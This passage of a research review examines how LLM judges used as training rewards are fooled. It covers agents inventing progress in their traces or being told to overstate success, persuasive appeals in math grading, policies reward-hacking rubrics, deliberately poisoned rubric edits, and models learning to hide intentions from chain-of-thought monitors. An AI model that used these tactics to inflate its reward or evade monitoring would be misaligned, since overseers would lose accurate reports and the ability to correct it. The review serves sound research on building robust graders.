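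Warning the judges to rely on the actions and screenshots, and not to trust the reasoning blindly, helped some more than others. With the warning, invented progress raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate by 18 points instead of 27, and Claude's by 3 instead of 7.5. For Pixtral 12B, a smaller open model, the increase was 32 points instead of 36.

More reasoning by the judge also helped, up to a point. Invented progress raised Claude's false-positive rate by about 36% when Claude had 1,000 tokens to think, but by about 22% when it had 8,000. Budgets above 8,000 tokens brought smaller or inconsistent gains. For GPT-4o, taking a majority vote over 32 judgments instead of 4 reduced the increase only from about 93% to 84%. These percentages seem to be relative to the starting rate rather than percentage points, because GPT-4o's figures in this test match its relative increase elsewhere in the paper.

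A smaller test used live agents instead of a fixed set of rewritten traces. The researchers ran two agents on 50 tasks and instructed one, without any extra training, to use confident language and describe any problem as minor. The two agents succeeded about equally often, but GPT-4o overstated the confident agent's success rate by 22.9 points and GLM-4.1V by 19.6.

### Rhetorical appeals in mathematics

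In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether short appeals that make no claim about the work itself can persuade judges. They added the appeals to wrong mathematical solutions and asked 14 judges to score the solutions from 0 to 5. GPT-4o had written the solutions, with deliberate errors, for up to 100 problems from each of six collections. The seven kinds of appeal included flattery, pity, a claim that an expert approved of the solution, a claim that most people agreed with it, and an appeal to consistency, which stated that the judge had supported the same kind of reasoning in the past.

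The effects were mostly small. Among the four judges whose results the paper reports in full, the largest increase from a single appeal was 8%, when an appeal to consistency raised GPT-3.5's average score on one collection from 3.88 to 4.19. Without any appeal, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge gave wrong solutions to MATH problems an average score of 3.57. Some of that may be reasonable partial credit, but the appeals affected the scores less than the judge's ordinary leniency did. Combining two appeals had a larger effect, raising this judge's average on another collection by as much as 10.6%.

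Hwang and colleagues counted any increase in the average score as a successful attack. An appeal with no real effect would therefore succeed about half the time by chance, which makes some judges look more vulnerable than they were. GPT-4o's average rose in only 14 of the 42 combinations of appeal and collection, so the appeals more often lowered its scores. The appeal claiming that most people agreed lowered its scores on all six collections.

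Larger judges were not consistently harder to persuade. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge's average score rose in 30 of the 42 combinations, compared with 40 for the 14-billion-parameter version. But the appeal to consistency raised the larger judge's scores by about 4.0% on average and the smaller one's by 2.4%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 judge was persuaded more often than the 8-billion-parameter one, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-4o mini. Hwang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are easier to persuade because they understand persuasive language better. The Qwen results fit a narrower claim, that larger judges ignore or penalize weak appeals but respond more to the most effective one.

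A change of 0.1 on a five-point scale would rarely matter in a benchmark, but it can matter a great deal in GRPO training, which divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a judge gives 3.5 to seven wrong solutions and 3.6 to an eighth that contains an appeal. The eighth gets an advantage of about 2.5, the same as if the judge had accepted it and rejected the other seven. Real differences in quality would usually spread the scores out and weaken this effect, but even a weak appeal could receive a strong reward on problems where all the attempts look about equally good.

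Hwang and colleagues also asked the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge to reason before scoring answers to problems from MATH. This tended to make the appeals more effective, because the judge often made the persuasive language part of its justification. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion weakened some appeals, including those to consistency and pity, but not others.

In the agent experiment, by contrast, longer reasoning made Claude harder to fool, possibly because Claude had actions and screenshots to consult, so more reasoning gave it more chances to notice a contradiction. The Qwen judge had only the solution and its own mathematical ability. The two judges' developers also trained them to reason differently, and neither study separates these explanations. Tu and colleagues' results can't separate them either, because none of their judges were told to reason first.

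### Hiding the trace from the judge

The simplest way to keep a trace from misleading the judge is to show the judge only the output, but this also removes evidence. When *Gaming the Judge* removed the original, unmanipulated reasoning from the judges' input, the judges recognized a smaller share of real successes. For o4-mini, the share fell by about 13 percentage points. When the judges did accept an agent's work as successful, they were not much more likely to be right than before. Without the reasoning, they probably had more trouble working out the purpose of the agent's actions.

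For mathematics, the harm from hiding the reasoning traces depends on the judge. Without the traces, Tu and colleagues' smallest Qwen judge accepted fewer wrong answers to GSM8K problems, but it rejected 24% of the right ones, compared with almost none when it saw the traces. In training, those right answers would go unrewarded. A developer choosing whether to hide the trace therefore needs to measure both kinds of error, preferably on answers from the policy that the judge will grade.

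Hiding a separate trace also doesn't remove persuasion from the output itself. Hwang and colleagues' appeals were part of the solutions being graded. A developer could hide everything in the solution except the final answer, but the judge would then have no steps to check, as with the bare "$34" for the shirt. A developer can't do this with an essay or a research report, because the argument is the output.

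*Gaming the Judge* suggests, but does not test, two alternatives that keep the trace: fine-tuning judges on manipulated reasoning, and having them verify each claim against the observations. Verification would have caught the wrong date in the Beppu example, since the click was recorded. It would help less with a factual question, where the judge may have nothing outside the trace to consult.

OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on September 29, 2026, recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. The stated purpose, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, is to prevent models from evading chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a separate system reads the reasoning for signs of misbehavior. The concern is how training affects the reasoning, rather than whether the reasoning persuades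 the grader.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why monitoring a model's reasoning trace could work. The trace may contain information that training rewards the model for leaving out of its output, such as an intention to misbehave. But if the grader also reads the trace and penalizes suspicious reasoning, the model can earn more reward by leaving the intention out of the trace too. The misbehavior might then continue without any written sign.

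OpenAI reported that graders had accidentally read chains of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's evidence that this did not make the models harder to monitor, and mostly agrees with the company's analysis.

Under OpenAI's approach, a monitor can still read a trace that the grader never sees. The monitor faces the same risk of being misled as any other judge that reads a trace, but training does not directly reward the policy for misleading it as long as the monitor's verdicts don't affect the reward.

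## Whether rubrics make a judge harder to fool

A rubric replaces one broad question about how good a response is with several narrower ones, such as whether it recommends the correct dose. This usually makes a judge more accurate on ordinary responses. Policies still learn to exploit rubric rewards, either by getting credit for criteria they haven't met or by meeting the criteria with responses that are worse overall.

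### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a rubric into a reward in three steps:

1. Before training, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually with a reference answer to work from. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. During training, the judge decides whether each response meets each criterion.
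3. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight: r = Σwⱼcⱼ / Σwⱼ. Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not.

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria have a weight of 0.9 and are phrased positively, so a response earns credit by avoiding the mistake.

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a six-week-old baby with a fever of 38.5 °C. A fever at this age needs urgent medical care. One answer says that the fever can mean a serious infection, lists a rash, limpness and trouble breathing as warning signs, and advises the parent to offer feeds often and see how the baby is in a few days. Another answer says only to take the baby to the emergency department now.

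| Criterion | Weight | Wait-and-see answer | Emergency answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent care | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why a fever is dangerous at this age | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Lists warning signs | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Mentions feeding or fluids | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.63 | 0.37 |

The judge applied the rubric correctly. The wait-and-see answer literally meets three criteria, and no criterion penalizes its dangerous advice. If these two answers appeared in the same GRPO group, training would favor the dangerous one. The essential criterion would need a weight above 1.7 to reverse the order, and each easy criterion added to the rubric raises that threshold.

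### The case for rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues argue that reward models trained on preferences tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. These features have less influence on a judge applying a narrow criterion. One criterion in their rubrics is whether the response recommends about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours, which a judge can check without assessing the writing. The rubric also lists what a good response should contain, which helps a judge that lacks knowledge of the subject.

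"Rubrics as Rewards" trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Compared with training on the judge's overall rating from 1 to 10, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more trustworthy, because those questions have an answer key. GPT-4o mini both provided the training reward and graded the HealthBench responses, so some of the HealthBench gain could come from the policy exploiting the judge's mistakes.

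Part of the benefit came from the reference answers. In a smaller experiment, policies trained on overall ratings scored 23.9% on HealthBench when the judge had no reference answer and 31.7% when it had one. Policies trained with rubrics scored 32.0% when the rubrics were written without reference answers and 35.9% when they were written with them. Rubrics written by people led to a similar score, 34.8%.

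The size of the model that wrote the rubrics mattered less. Without reference answers, rubrics from Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters produced scores of 31.9%, 31.1% and 32.7%, and GPT-4o's produced 34.2%. The score with rubrics from OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 32.4% to 35.9% when o3-mini could see reference answers.

Rubrics also helped judges of every size tell a good medical answer from a deliberately worsened version of it, and they helped the smallest judges most. This fits the capability view for ordinary errors, but nobody had optimized the worsened answers to win the judge's approval.

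### Higher agreement with the same weakness

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested rubrics with judges used to train other models. Its gold standard, gpt-oss-120b, wrote a rubric for each request, and the researchers gave these rubrics to a 14-billion-parameter direct-scoring judge. On ordinary responses, the rubrics raised agreement with the gold standard from 41.7 to 60.9 out of 100 for the untrained judge, and from 87.8 to 89.7 for a judge fine-tuned on the gold standard's scores.

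Policies trained against the fine-tuned judge showed the same kind of reward hacking whether or not the judge had rubrics. Agreement on ordinary responses again poorly predicted what happened in training.

A rubric lists what a response should contain, but the judge still has to check whether the response contains it. A clearer list won't help if the judge accepts a false claim that the response meets every requirement, and training can make such claims common.

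This experiment was a limited test of rubrics because the judge read the whole rubric and immediately gave one score. Requiring a verdict on each criterion might have made false claims harder to miss.

### Credit for criteria that responses don't meet

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The judge had to give a verdict and an explanation for every criterion. For comparison, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same responses against the same rubrics.

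Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. They then measured the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, most of the policy's apparent gains late in training were therefore false. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained against GPT-4o mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained against gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end of training. The stronger judge clearly helped, although the panel still rejected about a fifth of the new credit. Making the policy larger did not help. With 14- and 32-billion-parameter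 policies, the share of false credit under GPT-4o mini started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, as it had for the smaller policy.

The researchers used GPT-5.4 to help sort 53,447 cases of false credit into three types:

- In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion. For example, it might name a drug when the criterion asks for the drug and its dose.
- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response only implied or did not say.
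- In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or a mention of the general topic, in place of the specific claim.

GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions. A judge can read even a narrow criterion generously, so breaking a broad judgment into narrow ones still leaves room for interpretation.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without a stronger judge. They generated responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses were under the same policy without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training judge's scores kept rising almost to the end.

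### Qualities that no criterion covers

A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward a bad response, as in the fever example. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by asking the three-model panel to compare the original medical policy with the one trained against gpt-oss-120b. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

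On seven-point scales, the trained policy's responses improved by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Overall quality fell by about 1 point, compared with 2.3 points for the policy trained against GPT-4o mini. In science, it fell by 0.3 and 1.7 points respectively. The stronger judge also reduced the damage here, but the rubric scores did not show the remaining decline.

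The likely cause is that rubrics mostly list things to include. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that a response could meet by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% was on criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or check that something was absent. During training, responses went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the figure for the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether better-balanced rubrics would prevent the decline.

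Criteria for what a response should avoid, or pitfall criteria, are also hard to write because a response can be misleading or bloated in many ways. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their machine-written rubrics, the trained policy's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that the model writing the rubrics had trouble anticipating the policy's mistakes.

### Adding up the checks

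*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for a missed critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on medical rubrics, then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro score its HealthBench responses for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate, physician-written criteria about whether the response makes the right decision for the user.

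| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with shorter responses | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating based on the rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a failure condition | 36.8 | 35.0 |
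| One rewritten group for the whole rubric | 36.9 | 33.5 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose but appropriateness fell by more than half. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Another response didn't say to call emergency services until more than 2,000 characters in.

The researchers measured the incentive before any training by editing the original policy's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

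Grouping criteria changes this incentive. In the fever example, suppose the criteria about urgent care and the danger of fever must both be met to earn their combined weight, and the other two criteria form a second group. The wait-and-see answer then earns 0.37 instead of 0.63, and adding the instruction to get urgent care raises its score by 0.63 instead of 0.37. But the brief emergency answer earns nothing, because it doesn't explain the danger.

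Grouping the same criteria, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the weighted sum causes part of the problem. It can't be the whole cause, because appropriateness was still 17 points below the original policy's when the entire rubric was a single group, with nothing to add up. Missing criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues blame, could explain some of the rest.

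The effect also varied by subject. Training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna both preferred the original policy in medicine but disagreed in science, where GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3% of comparisons and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in only 1.2%. Whether training had helped or harmed the policy in science therefore depended on the choice of gold standard.

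### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. For instance, a policy may satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt by opening each answer with a summary. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Rubric Dropout* by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. They scored all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison within a GRPO group stayed fair.

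GPT-4o mini was the judge during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, provided the gold-standard scores. With the full rubric, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's gold-standard score on science questions had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Ignoring 30% of the criteria during training reduced the fall to 18.0 points, and ignoring 50% reduced it to 16.4. The peaks were similar, so ignoring criteria mainly slowed the decline. On medical questions, the average gold-standard score late in training was 30.1% when some criteria were ignored, compared with 28.2% with the full rubric.

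Dropping criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and doing so improved the results further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses in a group lowered the medical score to 27.0%. Yang and colleagues suspect that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria the policy is already learning to exploit.

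Other methods change the criteria themselves. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the policy's errors, while trying to preserve the original requirements. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in them before training starts. Revision during training can address exploits that nobody predicted, but only if the system revising the rubric identifies them as errors.

### Revisions that shift a judge's preferences

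Revising a rubric can also make a judge less accurate on other data without lowering its benchmark accuracy. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* by deliberately searching for such edits, measuring accuracy as agreement with human preferences. In the worst case, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge's accuracy rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on the safety benchmark used to approve the rubric, but fell from 82.6% to 54.7% on a different set of safety comparisons. The largest fall for helpfulness was 9.5 points.

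People and LLM evaluators tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals in blind comparisons, so reading the edited rubrics would not have exposed the problem. The edits also misled larger judges from other developers. Policies trained on the affected judge's preferences won about 40% of comparisons with policies trained under the original rubric.

The effect was smaller and less consistent without a deliberate search. When Ding and colleagues optimized rubrics only for benchmark accuracy, the Qwen judge's accuracy on other data fell by 0.9 to 4.7 points in three of four cases and rose by 2.4 points in the other. Ordinary rubric revision can therefore cause some of this drift by accident.

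Stronger checks gave limited protection against the deliberate edits. A majority vote of three judges reduced the largest fall from 27.9 points to 25.7. Requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark did not reduce it, but for helpfulness the same requirement cut the largest fall from 9.5 points to 4.3.

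## Reference answers and judges that solve the problem first

A rubric lists what a good response should contain, whereas a reference answer gives the judge the correct answer. The judge then only has to compare the response with the reference, which should take much less skill than solving the problem. Some judges with a reference still accept responses that contain no answer. A judge without a reference can write its own answer before grading, which works well when it can solve the problem but can make its grading worse when it can't.

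### What a reference answer adds

*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that models could correctly judge answers to questions they had answered wrongly, because the reference answer supplied what they didn't know. The models also showed no significant preference for their own answers.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measures the benefit as balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones. On 500 test pairs, the judge scored 0.645 without help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with only the reference. Part of the reference's advantage arose because the right answers in this test repeated the reference, so the judge could hardly mistake them for wrong ones.

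References helped less with summaries, which can be correct in many ways. With a reference, the judge flagged more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was within noise under one of the two scoring methods. A reference therefore helps most when only one answer is acceptable.

### Removing the question

These tests used ordinary answers, not the contentless ones that fooled many judges even when the judges had a reference. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest judges fail on contentless answers because they compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. The researchers got this idea from seeing Claude 4 sometimes do so despite its instructions. They seldom saw other models do it, so the explanation remains a conjecture for the large Qwen judges.

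As a partial test, they removed the question from the prompt, which left the judge nothing to solve. The table gives the share of contentless answers that each judge accepted with the question, then without it:

| Problems | Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% → 0.0% | 12.8% → 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% → 2.8% | 22.1% → 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% → 0.0% | 3.9% → 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% → 4.9% | 9.0% → 0.2% |
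| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% → 50.1% | 15.2% → 2.3% |

In mathematics, the larger judge was no longer easier to fool than the smaller one once the question was removed. The conjecture predicts this, because the larger judge can solve more of the problems. But the result could also have other causes. For example, "Thought process:" no longer looks like the beginning of a solution when there is no question. Even without the question, the smaller judge still accepted the word "Solution" on 22.2% of MATH problems.

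On NaturalReasoning, the larger judge still accepted half of the contentless answers. The reference answers there are often long, so the judge may have graded the reference instead of the response. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Deleting the question can also remove information the judge needs to compare an answer with the reference. If a question asks for a time in minutes and the reference is "180", a judge that can't see the question can't verify that "3 hours" is right. Zhao and colleagues recommend the method for mathematics and advise caution elsewhere. They report its effect on contentless answers but not on ordinary ones.

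### Comparing answers with a program

A developer can also have a program compare the response with the reference by fixed rules. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three such programs on answers to mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right. But the programs recognized only 86% of right answers on average, and 78% on a harder set of problems, because they missed answers in an unexpected form, such as 0.5π instead of 90°. They missed more right answers from stronger models, which can solve problems with more complicated answers.

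An LLM judge is more flexible than a program of this kind. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on VerifyBench, the program was right 67.0% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge was right 89.1% of the time. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong LLM judge matters most in training when answers are hard to check.

Huang and colleagues combined the two methods by sending an LLM judge only the answers that the program rejected. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning judge and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when the program alone supplied the reward.

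They then fine-tuned the judge for verification. Among the answers the program had rejected, the judge now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. Yet about 450 steps into training, the policy's reward jumped, and its score from GPT-4o, the gold standard, then fell steeply. The policy had learned to write either a single character, such as an opening brace, or long gibberish. Its best average on the benchmarks was 55.6%, lower than with the original, less accurate judge.

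The original judge was not robust either. In a test with fixed attacks, it accepted 23.6% of answers made up of empty symbols, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the judge. Another possible reason, based on experiments by Lyu and colleagues, is that the policy rarely wrote the patterns this judge accepted.

A different fine-tuned judge, xVerify-3B, resisted both the fixed attacks and exploitation during training. It gives its verdict without reasoning, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout the run. Huang and colleagues recommend judges of this kind, partly because written reasoning gives an attack more to influence. However, Zhao and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter judge also gave its verdict immediately and accepted two-thirds of answers with no content, so the lack of reasoning can't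 fully explain xVerify's resistance. Its training may matter more.

The same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did far better in Huang and colleagues' test, accepting only 1.2% of the attacks on average. The prompt may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues mention adding the question to the prompt only for the fine-tuned judges, so the Qwen model may not have seen it. If it did not, its low rate would match the 0.0% to 2.8% that Zhao and colleagues measured in mathematics after deleting the question. This explanation is an inference, and the two studies also used different attacks and instructions.

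### Self-play against a judge with no reference

Zhou studied judges without reference answers in a form of self-play where one model writes answers, judges them and trains on its own verdicts. In each of two rounds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions. Zhou then used direct preference optimization to train the model towards the answers it had accepted.

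The policy had to give a short answer in a fixed format, with its reasoning mode switched off. This kept its accuracy near 20%, so it produced many wrong answers that the judge could accept. On the 1,319 test questions, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy, measured with the hidden answer key, went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the judge's scores did not inflate, which shows that the judge's reward caused the inflation.

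The wrong answers had become more convincing. Zhou gave them to a frozen copy of the original judge, so a change in the judge could not explain the result. These answers were shorter than the wrong ones the judge had accepted before training, with a clean layout but faulty arithmetic.

The formula given earlier for how far a judge overstates the policy's accuracy comes from counting the answers it accepts. As before, a is the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate and m the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge accepts 1 − m of the right answers and f of the wrong ones, so the share of all answers that it accepts is

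p = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap:

p − a = (1 − a)f − am

Before training, accuracy was 20.9%, and the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected about 3.6% of right ones. The accepted wrong answers added 51.5 points to the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy, and the rejected right answers took away 0.8, leaving 50.7. In one of the three runs, the judge then came to accept 90.6% of wrong answers while accuracy stayed near 20%, so the gap grew to about 72 points. The average gap over all three runs was 73.5 points.

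The gap can't exceed 1 − a, because f can't exceed 1. When the policy's accuracy was 20.9%, the judge could overstate it by at most 79.1 percentage points, and self-play came close to that limit. On a related set of problems, where the policy could reason before answering, it was right 83.6% of the time, so the limit was 16.4 points. The gap reached 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the policy was right 89.3% of the time and the judge slightly understated its accuracy.

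This limit follows from the definitions if a is the policy's current accuracy, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. It can fail only if a is the accuracy before training, because training may lower accuracy. In one of Wang's experiments, accuracy fell from 33% to 9% while the judge came to accept every held-out answer. The gap was therefore 91 points, while the limit based on the starting accuracy was 67.

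In self-play with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as both policy and judge, the judge's scores inflated in only three of five runs. In those three, the share of answers it accepted rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, but accuracy did not improve. In the other two, neither the acceptance rate nor the false-positive rate rose.

### Larger judges and panels of judges

The wrong answers produced by self-play also fooled judges that weren't used in it. Zhou gave the small Qwen policy's answers to four other judges and to a panel of three that accepted an answer only if all three did. The last column of the table is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, in percentage points, so a judge that couldn't tell them apart would score zero.

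| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after self-play | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (used in self-play) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 31.3 → 5.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 36.0 → 10.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 37.7 → 16.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 27.0 → 8.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 20.7 → 5.1 |
| Panel of Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma | 43.8% → 55.2% | 31.1 → 8.6 |

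Larger Qwen judges were harder to fool, as in Wang's experiments. But the largest still accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong answers, even though nobody had trained the policy against that judge.

The panel provided little protection. It accepted 55.2% of the wrong answers after self-play, barely less than the Llama judge alone. If its members' errors had been independent, it would have accepted about 47%. The table shows the run with the least damage, but the average over three runs was 65%. All three judges newly accepted 255 answers after self-play, including 117 to questions where none of them had accepted the policy's earlier answer.

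Using the panel's verdict as the training reward was no better. In a smaller test with 128 questions, the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which was not on the panel, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. A policy trained to satisfy several judges at once seems to learn errors that other judges accept too.

Judges also share errors on ordinary answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By a standard formula, n judges with an average correlation of r are as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, which is about 3.5 for these ten. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were only as informative as 2.0 to 2.4 independent ones, and the best single judge outperformed the panel because the majority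 vote combined its verdicts with those of weaker judges.

Choosing better judges for a panel may not solve this problem. Hossain and colleagues found the strongest dependence among accurate frontier judges, including judges from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Better judges make fewer errors, but they are more likely to share the errors they do make. Using a different kind of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), specialized decision models made errors in the same places as LLM judges.

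Panels can still improve verdicts on ordinary answers when their members' errors differ enough. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, three judges with reference answers agreed with people more closely as a panel than individually. But it is risky to treat a panel's agreement as strong evidence after a policy has trained against one of its members or a similar judge.

### Writing an answer before grading

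Zhou next prompted the 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge to solve the problem itself before scoring, and to reject the answer if the judge was uncertain. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers from self-play. When the judge instead had to commit to its own final answer first and accept only a match, the rate fell to 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer the whole time.

A judge whose answer is independent of the policy's can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate f is therefore at most 1 − c, where c is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. Zhou estimates c at 0.93, so f should be at most 7%. The measured rate was below this bound because two wrong answers to the same arithmetic problem usually differ.

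The prompt that told the judge to solve the problem first produced a rate of 71.9%, about ten times this limit. The judge's verdicts therefore can't have come from an independent solution and an exact match. Either the policy's answer influenced the judge's solution, or the judge didn't base its verdict on a solution. Zhou emphasizes the first possibility, which psychologists call anchoring, but the experiment doesn't rule out the second. Writing an answer first also changed the acceptance rule from a general score to a match, so the order of the steps may not explain all of the improvement.

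This comparison used only 128 questions. The policy answered about 90 of them wrongly, so a rate of 1.2% means the judge accepted roughly one wrong answer. A larger test, on all 1,319 questions, gave similar results. A judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones, both before and after self-play. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge that wrote its own answer first accepted 3.5% of the wrong answers.

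Some of the improvement may come from giving the judge more tokens to work with. Zhou limited the ordinary judge to 256 tokens. In the experiments with a Gemma policy, the judge that solved the problems without seeing the policy's answers had up to 2,048 tokens and its reasoning mode switched on. It accepted 0.5% to 1.0% of the wrong answers, while the ordinary judge accepted 62% to 64% of the same answers. Giving both judges the same number of tokens would show how much it helps to solve the problem before seeing the answer.

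The method also worked as a reward. Zhou repeated the self-play with the judge solving each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. Training no longer rewarded convincing mistakes, but the policy's accuracy hardly changed.

The paper's main experiments use grade-school arithmetic, which suits the method. For open-ended work, Zhou, the only author, suggests that the judge could first commit to a rubric or a set of tests, but leaves this for future research.

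### When the judge can't solve the problem

Zhou tested a less capable judge in experiments with code. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems, a judge chose the best, and hidden unit tests checked the choice. When the policy's own model was the judge, choosing among 16 programs instead of taking one at random raised the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true pass rate from 0.20 to 0.588, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

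The table shows the gap after selection from 16 programs. In the last column, the judge had to write its own complete program before grading, instead of an outline of a solution.

| Judge | Ordinary scoring | Outline first | Full program first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3 4B | not reported | 0.308 | not reported |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.378 | 0.227 | 0.231 |
| Qwen3 14B | not reported | 0.225 | 0.197 |

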